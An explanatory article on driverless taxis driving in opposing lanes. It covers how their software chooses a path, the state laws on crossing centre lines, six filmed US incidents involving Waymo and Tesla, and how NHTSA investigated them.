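# Robotaxis on the wrong side of the road: how driverless cars fail in city traffic and how the failures are investigated

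## How a driverless taxi chooses its path, and when crossing the centre line is an error

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving within stated limits. Most robotaxis have no human driver aboard, though some services put a safety monitor in the car. In American cities, robotaxis have turned into opposing lanes (those for oncoming traffic), stopped there facing other drivers, driven past cones, hit poles and chains, and passed stopped school buses. Waymo, the largest operator, publishes figures showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. These two facts are compatible, but understanding why requires knowing how the car picks its path down an ordinary street and when crossing the centre line is a mistake.

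Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In January 2026, it told California's utilities regulator that it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in four states (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026). In a February letter to Senator Edward Markey, it said its fleet had over 3,000 cars. By November, it was providing more than half a million trips a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Amazon's Zoox is far smaller. A recall report from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), on software that ran from April to July, lists 105 Zoox robotaxis. Tesla has operated a service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025.

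Each service has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its ADS is designed to drive. The ODD in Waymo's January filing covered every type of road from freeways to driveways, at all speed limits and all hours, and included rain and fog but not widespread snow or ice. The company or a regulator can narrow its operations at any time; Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. An ordinary city street with a truck in the way is well within the ODD, so an operator cannot blame a failure there on conditions the car was not designed to handle.

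### One block, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi is heading north on a two-way street with one lane in each direction and a yellow line between them. Halfway up the block, a double-parked delivery truck fills the northbound lane. A cyclist is riding just ahead of the robotaxi, and a car is coming south.

The robotaxi first has to work out where it is. Waymo (2020) explained that its staff build a three-dimensional map of an area, including kerbs, lane markers, signs and traffic lights, before any car drives there. The car then matches live sensor data against the map and does not rely on GPS alone. From this match it can determine, for example, that it is in a northbound lane and that the lane beside it is southbound. If the markings on the street no longer fit the map, the system can detect the difference, reroute the car and alert the operations centre, which passes the change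 to the rest of the fleet. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", one more input alongside the sensors, which frees computing power for whatever is new on the street.

Three kinds of sensor supply the live data. Lidar bounces laser pulses off the truck to measure its shape and distance. Cameras pick up colour and text, such as the colour of hazard lights or the words on a temporary sign. Radar measures the speed of the southbound car and keeps working in rain and fog. Waymo's 2020 sensors could detect objects up to 300 m away.

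Perception turns this data into a list of objects, each with a type, a speed and a heading. The truck is hard to interpret because a truck queuing at a red light is also a large stationary object in the lane, but the car should wait behind that one rather than go around it. The clues that distinguish the two are small: hazard lights, an open door, no vehicle ahead of the truck, a green light further on.

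The software next forecasts several possible paths for everything that moves and weights each by how likely it is. Zoox's forecasts usually reach about eight seconds ahead and are updated every tenth of a second, according to The Robot Report. On this block, the cyclist will probably swing out around the truck too, and the southbound car will probably keep coming, though it might slow to let someone through.

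Planning then selects a path and a speed. The robotaxi can wait behind the truck, go round it, or turn off and take another street. Each option involves a trade-off between getting the passenger to the destination, leaving the cyclist room and obeying the law on crossing the yellow line. A control function converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration.

Waymo and Zoox both add a separate check before the car acts. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the planned path is safe. It can veto the main system's plan (The Next Web, 2026). Waymo's equivalent tests each path against physical limits and traffic law. The difference may matter for lane errors, because a checker that looked only for collisions would not block a path into an empty opposing lane if it led to no collision in the next few seconds.

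If the system cannot safely continue, it falls back on what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop at the kerb or, failing that, in the lane. This assumes that a stopped car can do less harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cases where that assumption failed, including a 2023 episode in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the travel lanes of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. On the block with the truck, a robotaxi that stops before pulling out is only a nuisance, but one that becomes unsure halfway round the truck may stop in the opposing lane.

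### Help from outside the car

When a robotaxi's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request remote assistance from staff outside the car, who answer questions or suggest a path. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that its agents never drive, that the ADS can use or reject their advice, and that most requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. Zoox's staff also give only guidance. Tesla's operators, however, may take direct control as a last resort to move a car out of a bad position. They can take over only at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph.

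How often this happens is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises all seven companies that Markey questioned for refusing to give a rate. Waymo's own figures do limit the average time its agents could spend on a trip. The company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and gave more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour if they were spread evenly. Even if the agents never paused, they would have had less than two minutes for the average trip. That is far too little time for them to be secretly driving the cars, but it is enough for their help to matter at difficult moments.

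Markey's office worries about transmission delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 3.4 m in 250 milliseconds. The human response takes longer. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the same car covers 67 m in five seconds. A suggestion from either country to pull round the truck may therefore be out of date when it arrives, so the ADS has to check the opposing lane again before it moves.

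### How much of this is now one network

By 2026, not every company still used a separate program for each of the steps above. Early developers wrote one module to find pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights, an arrangement that Waymo now calls "modular spaghetti".

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what replaced it. One learned component quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects. A second, a vision-language model (a network that handles images together with text) trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a third component that merges prediction and planning by forecasting what other road users will do and generating the car's own path. Conference slides from Waymo show the same arrangement, with a single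 decoder producing both driving actions and forecasts. The full models are too big for a car, so engineers train smaller models to imitate them and install those.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that, according to Tesla, the company replaced its modular code a couple of years before 2025 with an end-to-end network, which learns the whole task from sensor input to driving output. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modules had been easier to debug but that writing human values into code had proved too difficult. Zoox's system is the closest to the older modular design. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* described perception, prediction and planning as running in order. In 2026 Zoox still listed five functions (localization, perception, prediction, planning and control),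 though machine learning does much of the work within them.

These labels probably exaggerate the differences between the companies. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov pointed out in an interview that "end-to-end" describes training in which error signals flow back through the whole network, and that a network with modules can be trained this way too, as Waymo's is. Understanding AI suspects that both camps overstate their differences. That suspicion seems fair, since nearly everything public about these systems comes from the companies that sell them.

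The design still affects how easily engineers can explain a failure. If the system keeps a readable list of objects, an engineer can look up whether it classified the truck as parked or queueing. With a single network, it may be hard to tell whether the system misclassified the truck or chose the wrong response to it. A phrase like "wrong forecast" therefore describes the task that failed, which may not correspond to any particular piece of code.

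### When the law allows a crossing

American states require drivers to keep to the right half of the road, with listed exceptions. The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* allows a driver to move left of centre when an obstruction, such as a double-parked truck, makes it necessary. The driver must yield to any vehicle that is moving properly on the unobstructed side and "is an immediate hazard", according to Justia's *Section 545.051. Driving on Right Side of Roadway* (2023). FindLaw's *Texas Transportation Code* shows that the same exception applies on two-way roads with four or more lanes.

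California's wording is stricter. The exceptions in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21650* include a right half closed for construction or repair, a road that is too narrow, and overtaking a vehicle "proceeding in the same direction", which does not describe a parked truck. Where the centre line is a double yellow, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21460* forbids driving to the left of it except as that section permits. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* lists the exceptions for learners: certain carpool lanes, signs that direct traffic across because one side is closed or blocked, and left turns into driveways or U-turns. It does not list a delivery truck stopped with its flashers on, though a human driver would often go round one anyway. An ADS that never crossed a double yellow would wait until the delivery was done, so its developers have to decide when it may cross,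 and NHTSA has asked Waymo to explain how it makes that decision.

Arizona Legislature's *28-726. Limitations on driving to left of roadway center* prohibits otherwise permitted moves to the left where they would be dangerous, including near a crest or curve that hides oncoming traffic and within 100 feet of an intersection.

It helps to keep three kinds of event apart, because on a short video they can look identical.

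A driverless taxi is justified in crossing the centre line if a real obstruction blocks its lane and enough of the road is clear, as long as it yields to other traffic and returns to its lane once it is past. A careful human driver would do much the same.

A crossing is unnecessary when the car's own lane is usable, or would be after a short wait. For example, the car may swing wide on a right turn, cut the corner on a left turn, or pull out around vehicles that are only waiting for a light. Zoox has recalled software over lane crossings near intersections. The car may return to its own side within a second or two, and often there is no oncoming traffic, but the crossing still creates an avoidable risk.

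Driving against traffic is the worst kind of centre-line error. The car uses the opposing lane as though it were its own. Because it isn't passing an obstruction, there is no point at which it would naturally return to its lane, and each oncoming vehicle brings a new risk of collision.

A crossing that was justified for the first five seconds can become an error in the next five. For example, a robotaxi may properly pull out around the truck, then continue on the wrong side because the cars beyond have closed up and left no gap.

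### How much road a crossing needs

If the robotaxi has to drive 30 m in the opposing lane to pass the truck, and does so at 6 m/s (about 13 mph), the manoeuvre takes 30 ÷ 6 = 5 seconds. An oncoming car travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) covers 67 m in that time. The oncoming car must therefore be at least 30 + 67 = 97 m away when the robotaxi pulls out, and at that distance the two meet just as the robotaxi leaves the lane. A two-second safety margin adds 27 m, for a total of about 124 m.

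In Arizona, an overtaking driver must return to the right side of the road before coming within 100 feet (about 30 m) of an approaching vehicle, according to Justia's *28-725. Limitations on overtaking on the left* (2023). The rule concerns overtaking a moving vehicle, so it does not strictly govern passing a parked truck, but using 30 m as the margin would put the clear distance at around 127 m.

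Driving slowly can make the pass harder. If the robotaxi creeps past at 3 m/s, the manoeuvre takes ten seconds, the oncoming car covers 134 m, and the road must be clear for 164 m. Zoox's forecasts usually cover only about eight seconds, so a car with that horizon would begin the pass without a forecast for its end. Sensor range is less of a problem on paper, since Waymo's 2020 figure of 300 m is ample. But a truck blocks the view of a car that has pulled up close behind it, so the robotaxi may have to stay farther back or edge out before its sensors can cover 97 m of the opposing lane.

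If the robotaxi stops in the opposing lane, an oncoming driver travelling at 13.4 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds covers 20 m before touching the brake. Braking at 7 m/s², a hard stop on dry road, takes another 13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 13 m. The total is about 33 m, or roughly seven car lengths. On a straight, well-lit street, most drivers will have that much room and will stop without a collision.

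A driver who comes round a bend and first sees the robotaxi at 25 m has only 5 m left to brake after reacting, and hits it at about 10.5 m/s (24 mph). If the robotaxi is rolling forward at 6 m/s instead of standing still, it travels another 20 m while the driver reacts and brakes, so the distance needed to avoid a crash rises from 33 m to about 53 m. The same software error can therefore be harmless on one street and serious on another, which is one reason why crash counts are a poor measure of how many errors the software makes.

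### Five ways to go wrong

Tandon and colleagues sort their incidents by whether perception, planning or control failed. Slightly finer categories are more useful for lane errors, and a single event may fall into more than one.

The first is a missed or misclassified object. The robotaxi mistakes a queue of traffic for a parked truck and pulls out around it, or does not detect something at all. For example, according to the NHTSA recall report on 105 Zoox cars, their software might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes.

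In a forecasting error, the car detects an object but wrongly predicts what it will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) followed a collision in Las Vegas between an empty Zoox robotaxi and a passenger car, with no injuries. Zoox said that at speeds over 40 mph its vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle would do. The confidence matters as much as the inaccuracy, because a planner has reason to leave room for two possibilities when the forecast rates them nearly equally likely, but not when it treats one as nearly certain.

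A wrong ranking of goals is harder to spot from outside. The car identifies everything around it correctly and predicts its movement well, but still crosses the line because its scoring ranks making the turn, or keeping a junction clear, above staying in its lane. A fallback stop in a bad place can have the same cause, if the system gives a lot of weight to stopping and little to where it stops.

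An outdated map or route misrepresents the street. If a crew repaints the lanes or moves a barrier, the stored lane may point the wrong way. Waymo's cars compare the map with sensor data to detect such changes, but they have to do so in time. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) asked the company how it handles traffic control devices that are moved after mapping is complete.

Finally, a car can make an error by following wrong advice from a remote agent. The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems would refuse an unsafe suggestion. But his office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Refusal works well when the suggested path runs into something the car has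 already detected, such as a cyclist. It works much less well when the car has requested help interpreting a scene, because the car must then check an answer it could not work out for itself.

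## What videos, passengers and police recorded

The public knows about robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road mostly from people who happened to be filming. Between April 2024 and June 2026, cyclists, motorists, a passenger and a police officer documented six cases in enough detail to reconstruct them. Five involved Waymo cars and one involved a Tesla. None led to a reported collision, and the companies explained only some of them.

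### An overtaking manoeuvre in San Francisco

On Friday 19 April 2024, at about 9:30 pm according to The Washington Times (2024), a Waymo carrying a passenger was heading west through downtown San Francisco behind a crowd of people on electric scooters and unicycles. It crossed a double yellow line to pass them and stayed on the wrong side for nearly two blocks. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Wrong-Way Waymo Avoided San Francisco Crash, Company Says* (2024) reports that the Waymo used the eastbound lane nearest the centre while four oncoming vehicles passed in the outer one. heise's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* reports that it spent a little over 30 seconds on the wrong side.

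Reports differ on whether the car returned to its side of the road by itself. Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Into Oncoming Lane To Avoid Unicyclists* quotes a rider shouting "Wrong way, Waymo" and reports that the car returned only after a unicyclist pulled in front of it. heise gives the same order of events. The Washington Times reports that the car had already crossed back when the unicyclist made it stop. If Jalopnik and heise are right, the software may have had no plan to return at that point.

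Waymo told the Chronicle that the car had detected "a risk of a person within that crowd who had fallen down" and had begun to pass when the opposing lane was clear. The company said the car then stayed in that lane "for longer than necessary" to avoid cutting the riders off. heise thought the video cast doubt on this account because it shows several cars coming towards the robotaxi. That objection seems weak, since Waymo said only that the lane was clear when the car began to pass, and the oncoming cars were in the next lane.

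A better objection is that the car could have left the riders room by slowing down and dropping in behind them, without driving two blocks in the opposing lane. If Waymo's account is accurate, crossing over may have been justified at first, but the car stayed there longer than necessary, probably because its planner ranked distance from the riders above returning to its own side.

### Two left turns in Tempe

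Two events on Rural Road in Tempe, Arizona, are easy to confuse. Video of the earlier one spread in early May 2024. ABC10 reported that a Waymo was trying to turn left onto Rural Road just north of the US 60 freeway, but cars queuing at a light blocked its way. It paused and then turned into oncoming traffic. Fox Business' *Waymo, Zoox self-driving cars under federal investigation following reported traffic violations, collisions* adds that the car had come out of a parking lot and continued past the person filming. Neither outlet says how long this lasted. Waymo did not immediately answer ABC10's questions and gave Fox Business only a general statement about its safety record.

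That month, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of 31 incidents as part of a federal investigation. The unicycle case is entry 21 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). That entry names San Francisco and mentions overtaking vulnerable road users. The Tempe clip could be entry 22, which describes a car in an opposing lane "when attempting to enter traffic", or entry 23, which describes behaviour after an attempted left turn. Both descriptions fit a car turning left out of a parking lot, and neither entry names a city.

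The number in the link to an X post encodes the time of posting. Entry 22's post dates from 23 April and entry 23's from 8 May (UTC), so entry 23 is the better match for a clip that spread in early May. Entry 22 could show a different event or be an earlier upload of the same video.

The second Tempe event happened in August 2024, too late to be included in the list. Aiselyn Anaya-Hall and Emmie Wuest, recent Arizona State University graduates, filmed it from an oncoming car near the campus. Wuest told The State Press (2024) that the Waymo was trying to turn left at Lemon Street when the light turned red, and that it continued into oncoming traffic. KAIT's *Women scream as self-driving Waymo car heads into oncoming traffic toward them* (2024) places the event near Apache Boulevard instead.

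The women told ABC13 that the car came into their lane after its turn and kept going, and that they got out of the way because they feared a head-on crash. This case was more serious than the one in San Francisco, where the oncoming vehicles had their own lane, because avoiding a crash depended partly on a human driver moving aside.

### Roadworks in Phoenix

Just after 11 am on 19 June 2024, a Phoenix police officer saw a Waymo travelling east in westbound lanes beside roadworks. IoT World Today's *Phoenix Police Officer Bemused After Pulling Over Driverless Waymo Taxi* gives the location as Seventh Avenue and West Osborn Road, and reports that the car was empty and no other vehicle was involved. The body-camera footage shows the officer walking up to the car afterwards, so the evidence for the wrong-way driving is Waymo's admission and the officer's description, which FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless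 Waymo gets pulled over by police* also reports.

The Independent's *Nobody's home* gives the fullest version of Waymo's statement. Waymo said the car had nobody in it when it "encountered inconsistent construction signage" and briefly entered an oncoming lane. Something then blocked its way back for about 30 seconds, but Waymo did not say what. The car moved forward to clear the intersection and pulled into a parking lot.

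The officer told a passer-by that when he put his lights on, the car "takes off in the intersection". Putman writes in *BWC* that, according to police dispatch records, it also ran a red light and "freaked out". Waymo and the police may be describing the same movement, since a car leaving an intersection to make room for a police stop could cross on red. But the published parts of Waymo's statement don't mention a red light.

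The officer issued no citation, and a line in the dispatch records reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER". But Arizona's transportation department had told ABC10 after the first Tempe clip that an officer can cite the car's owner. Tempe police described the procedure, in which a Waymo roadside worker comes out to accept the citation.

### A change of route in Austin

The Tesla case is the only one that a passenger filmed from start to finish. Tesla began paid rides in Austin on Sunday 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos*, 2025), each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Rob Maurer, a Tesla investor and former podcaster, recorded his whole ride of over 22 minutes, according to The Auto Wire. The ride was largely uneventful apart from one episode about seven minutes in (Engadget's *Tesla's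 first robotaxi rides are already running into a few bumps*).

The Model Y entered an intersection from a left-turn lane with its indicator on. The steering wheel then jerked left and right while the navigation display, according to Futurism, switched between two routes. The car went straight instead of turning and entered the empty left-turn lane for oncoming traffic. It then crossed a double yellow line to return to its own side (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane*, 2025).

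Viewers disagree about what happened even when the recording is continuous. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis face scrutiny after erratic driving caught on camera* (2025) reports that the car spent 10 seconds in the opposing lane, while Carrier Management (2025) reports about six. Presumably they started or stopped timing at different points. Fortune (2025) quotes Maurer as saying that the car was "obviously" on the wrong side. He also said that there were no vehicles in sight and so no safety issue. But a horn sounds in his video, and Carrier Management attributes it to a car behind, so the road was not empty, though he was probably right that nothing was coming towards him.

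The monitor did not prevent the error. Another video from the launch shows a monitor pressing a button to stop the car as a delivery truck reverses towards it. Stopping is useful in that situation, but in an opposing lane it would leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

Tesla gave no public explanation in the days that followed, according to *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). NHTSA wrote to the company on 1 July with questions about the service. Tesla asked the agency to keep its answers confidential, and no public version exists (Bloomberg, *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month*, 2025). The theory that a late change of route caused the error therefore rests on Maurer's footage of the wheel and the screen. It is a good guess, but the flickering route could also have been a symptom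 of another fault.

### Inglewood, and cases with less detail

In June 2026, Kimoon Kim filmed a Waymo to the left of a double yellow line near Century and Crenshaw boulevards in Inglewood, California, in heavy World Cup traffic. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) describes the car both as stopped there and as heading towards oncoming traffic. The car then cut back into the correct lane in front of a driver, who said he had feared a serious crash. The story includes no explanation from Waymo and no information on how long the car was in the wrong lane. ABC7 San Francisco published the same text two days later in *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026), so the second story adds no evidence.

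Less complete reports continued to appear. In December 2025, a driver in Austin filmed a Waymo driving the wrong way along a frontage road of Interstate 35 before it turned into a petrol station (The Washington Times (2025)). Alvarez (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between it and a second Waymo. Waymo had evidently not eliminated the error by November 2026.

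No wrong-side case outside the United States appears to be as well documented. The best-known failure abroad in 2026 was a stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March, when at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, got stuck in the road, according to Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". The absence of foreign clips is weak evidence that foreign robotaxis keep to their side, since it also depends on who films, where they post and which languages reporters read.

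### How the cases began

| Case | What came before the crossing | Time on the wrong side | Oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, April 2024 | Overtaking a crowd of riders | About 30 seconds | Four vehicles, in the next lane |
| Tempe, May 2024 | A queue blocking a left turn | Not reported | Yes, number not reported |
| Phoenix, June 2024 | Roadworks with inconsistent signs | About 30 seconds or more | None, according to Waymo |
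| Tempe, August 2024 | A light turning red during a left turn | Not reported | One car moved aside |
| Austin (Tesla), June 2025 | A left turn abandoned, apparently for a new route | 6 to 10 seconds | None in the opposing lane |
| Inglewood, June 2026 | Unknown, in heavy traffic | Not reported | Yes, number not reported |

Only the Phoenix case began with a changed road layout, a problem one might expect for a car that relies on a map. In three others, the car was already committed to a turn when a queue, a signal or its own route got in the way. A careful human driver would usually wait, or give up the turn and continue in a lawful lane.

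The San Francisco and Phoenix cars stayed in the oncoming lane for so long that no check when they pulled out could have shown it would remain clear. A car approaching at 30 mph covers about 400 m in 30 seconds, and in a city, a car that far away may be hidden behind other traffic or still on a side street. To stay safe, the robotaxis had to keep checking for oncoming cars until they were back on their own side.

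The same kind of pressure can also make a robotaxi block a street rather than drive into oncoming traffic, as the car in Tempe did. Politico's *What a traffic jam taught Los Angeles about the Olympics* (2026) recounts how Paul Krekorian, the city official in charge of major events, got stuck on an Inglewood side street on his way to a World Cup match. At the head of the line, a Waymo was waiting to turn left onto Manchester Boulevard, a turn that Krekorian said it was "never, ever going to be able to make". Software that pushes through blocked turns more readily should cause fewer jams, but it would probably make more errors like the one in Tempe.

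### What a clip leaves out

A good clip is strong evidence of what the car did but much weaker evidence of why. It can show the car's lane and direction, the road markings and often the nearby traffic, and viewers can check a company's statement against it.

The first Tempe clip has three possible explanations that would look the same from the next car. The software may have misidentified the oncoming lanes as a free way round the queue, it may have identified them correctly and still scored the manoeuvre as acceptable, or a remote agent may have suggested the path. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, suggested to ABC10 that a car can be hesitant or confused when it meets something it has not experienced before. That is reasonable in general, but a queue across a parking lot exit is ordinary in city traffic, so novelty seems an unlikely explanation here.

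In its letter, NHTSA asked for video of each incident without a reportable crash, from at least 30 seconds before the potential violation to at least 30 seconds after it. The agency also requested any footage of remote assistance, an explanation of the car's decision-making, and a rendering that aligns the car's planned path with the predicted movements of other road users. In a second letter, it asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and whether any system had been degraded. A bystander's phone captures none of this. Many bystanders also begin filming only after a car has started driving incorrectly, so their videos often miss the cause.

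Even a conversation with the company's staff can mislead. In Phoenix, the officer spoke to a rider-support agent, whose job is to talk to people in and around the car. That call does not show whether a different employee had been advising the driving software a minute earlier. After Waymo grew in 2024, the Phoenix station ABC15 asked how often humans intervene in "fully autonomous" rides. The companies have since declined to give Senator Markey a figure.

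Company statements supply some of the missing information, because only the operator has the logs, but they are brief and come from the party with the most to lose. In the San Francisco case, Waymo conceded that its car had stayed too long in the opposing lane, which viewers could check for themselves. Nobody outside the company could confirm whether a rider had fallen.

### Why these clips and not others

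Clips also can't show how often the error happens, because a wrong-side crossing becomes public only if someone films it, posts it and attracts enough viewers for a newsroom to notice. An error on a busy street in the evening is more likely to be filmed than one on an industrial road at 4 am, and a funny clip of a robotaxi stuck behind unicycles is more likely to spread than one of a robotaxi cutting a corner.

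View counts mostly reflect how entertaining a video is. A video of a Waymo trying to turn left into oncoming traffic in the Bay Area had over 13 million views, according to BroBible's *California Driver Films Waymo Trying To Make A Left Turn*. Another, of a Waymo trying to get round a police roadblock on a freeway in November 2026, had more than 3.3 million. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the highway patrol confirmed the sequence of events, which makes the second video much better evidence despite its smaller audience.

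Popular lists mix wrong-way driving with other failures. BroBible's *7 Times Driverless Waymo Taxis Caused Chaos By Driving The Wrong Way* includes a car that blocked an ambulance, one on light-rail tracks and one that drove into an armed police stop, none of which was driving in an opposing lane. A reader who relied on the headline would count nearly twice as many wrong-way cases as the list contains.

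The number of clips is a poor guide to how often robotaxis drive on the wrong side of the road, because it also depends on what fraction of cases people film and post. Waymo's half a million trips a week come to about 26 million a year. Suppose 12 clips of wrong-side driving appear in a year. If people film and post every case, the rate is one in about 2.2 million trips. If they post only one case in a hundred, there were 1,200 cases, or one in about 22,000 trips.

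Trends in the number of clips are also hard to interpret. ABC15 reported that Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid trips a week by the end of October 2024, triple the June figure, which implies about 50,000 in June. Weekly trips have since grown to roughly ten times the June level, and the number of clips could have grown as much without any change in the error rate. Bystanders may also lose interest as robotaxis become familiar, which would reduce the number of clips.

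Clips are a particularly poor basis for comparing robotaxis with human drivers. People also turn into the wrong lane, but bystanders have less reason to post a video of it, and reporters have no company to call.

This problem affects the Tesla recording less, because Maurer was filming before anything went wrong and the fleet had only a dozen or so cars on its first day. An error under those conditions suggests that such errors were not extremely rare in that version of the software, though one event is not enough to estimate a rate. Later evidence also suggests this. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a case on Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance software from which Tesla developed its robotaxi system. The agency had four crash reports, six complaints and one media report of cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane.

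### Errors that need no crash report

Despite these limits, recordings capture incidents that official data largely miss. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes, so it doesn't cover a car that drives two blocks in an opposing lane without hitting anything. When NHTSA opened its Waymo investigation in May 2024, it separated the collisions that the company had reported from other incidents, such as driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic. TechSpot reports that the investigation originally covered 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations, and that the opposing-lane incidents came to light through publicly available reports.

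The longer list that the agency sent Waymo later that month has 20 entries with crash-report numbers and 11 that link to posts on Reddit, X, YouTube or Instagram. Those 11 include one about a car that repeatedly left its lane while driving behind a towed tree. They also include both entries that explicitly mention an opposing lane, neither of which would have been on the list without the posts.

Publicity can also prompt an explanation. In Phoenix, Waymo issued its account of the construction signs after a photograph of the traffic stop on Reddit attracted local reporters. In Austin, NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch. The product-liability lawyer Jason Turchin pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez that such contact is not a formal investigation. But a clip with a place and a time is enough for the agency to identify the car and demand its logs.

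## How regulators investigate a driving failure

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve driving software in advance, but it can demand a company's logs and steps in if it suspects a defect. When a human drives, NHTSA deals with the car, the state licenses the driver and the police write the tickets. But a robotaxi's driver is part of the car, so driving in an opposing lane may be both a traffic offence and a vehicle defect, and several bodies can look into it.

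The federal case most relevant to this error is PE24016, a preliminary evaluation of Waymo. A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA opened this one on 13 May 2024 and announced its closure on 25 July 2025. The agency's list of incidents included the San Francisco unicycle case and probably the first Tempe turn.

### Twenty-two reports

No set number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. A single collision led NHTSA to open case PE26001 in January 2026, five days after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

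NHTSA opened case PE24016 with 22 reports, including 17 crashes and no injuries, from a fleet it estimated at 444 cars. According to its opening summary, *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the Waymo was the only vehicle in operation. That made these crashes easier to judge than most, because no other driver could share the blame. NHTSA also included some cases in which a test driver was supervising and the automated driving system (ADS) disengaged just before the incident. This was sensible, because whatever put the car on course for the object had probably already happened by then.

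In one month that spring, the office opened at least four investigations into vehicles that do some or all of the driving (Fortune, 2024).

Ten days after opening the case, NHTSA sent Waymo the list of 31 incidents, which added three crash reports and six public posts to the original 22. It gave the company until 11 June to answer. That same day it sent a much broader letter, with eleven requests and a deadline of 6 August.

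### What counted as a failure

The May letter covered only the incidents on the list. In the June letter, NHTSA defined the behaviour it was interested in, so Waymo had to search its own records for more examples. The definition covers:

- touching a stationary object or vehicle in a way that caused damage or injury, or reasonably could have;
- responding wrongly to a traffic control device, or to something the car mistook for one, for instance by driving into a construction zone;
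- driving in a way that probably broke traffic law, with "inappropriately driving in opposing lane(s) of travel" among the examples.

The word "inappropriately" excludes proper uses of the opposing lane, such as passing a double-parked truck. NHTSA did not define the word, so Waymo had to decide which of its cars' crossings were inappropriate. Under the letter's definitions, lane markings are traffic control devices, so a car that wrongly crosses a double yellow line could fall into two of the letter's categories.

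This approach has a gap because, beyond the listed incidents, Waymo had to report events only if it was "aware of an allegation". If a car cut a corner on an empty street and neither a bystander nor Waymo's own monitoring detected it, Waymo had nothing to report. NHTSA seems to have anticipated the problem, since it also asked how Waymo had searched its records and how it checks that its cars obey traffic law.

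In both letters, NHTSA explained its concern by citing collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That phrase is not part of the formal definition, but it shows that the agency was comparing the car with a competent driver facing the same gate, rather than comparing the fleet's crash rate with the average driver's. A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still hit gates that almost any driver would avoid.

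Waymo may have preferred the comparison of crash rates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, mentions "ongoing discussions" with NHTSA about how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles. It does not give Waymo's argument, but the natural one would be that a car that injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do is not an unreasonable risk, even if it occasionally hits a chain without injuring anyone.

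A manufacturer of ordinary cars has to recall a model with a faulty brake hose even if its safety record is outstanding. This argument for a recall seems the stronger one when a software update can remove the fault, because the fleet then keeps all its other advantages. Waymo eventually filed the recall, though it described the decision as a way to fulfil its reporting obligations.

### What each piece of evidence could settle

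NHTSA's demands are easiest to understand when applied to a particular event, such as the San Francisco case in which a Waymo pulled out to pass a crowd of riders.

Video of the 30 seconds before the crossing might show whether a rider fell, as Waymo suggested, and whether the lane was clear when the car pulled out. It would also show the car's approach, including any earlier mistakes.

The rendering of planned and predicted paths that NHTSA requested is probably more valuable, because it shows where the software planned to drive and how it predicted others would move. If the planned path kept curving back to the right but the riders kept filling the gap, the planner was searching for a route back and not finding one. If the path ran straight down the opposing lane, the software had no plan to return. If the software had forecast that a rider would swerve left, the fault may lie in prediction.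 Each of these problems would need a different repair.

If a company's software produced no readable forecasts, investigators would have to rely on the video and on tests.

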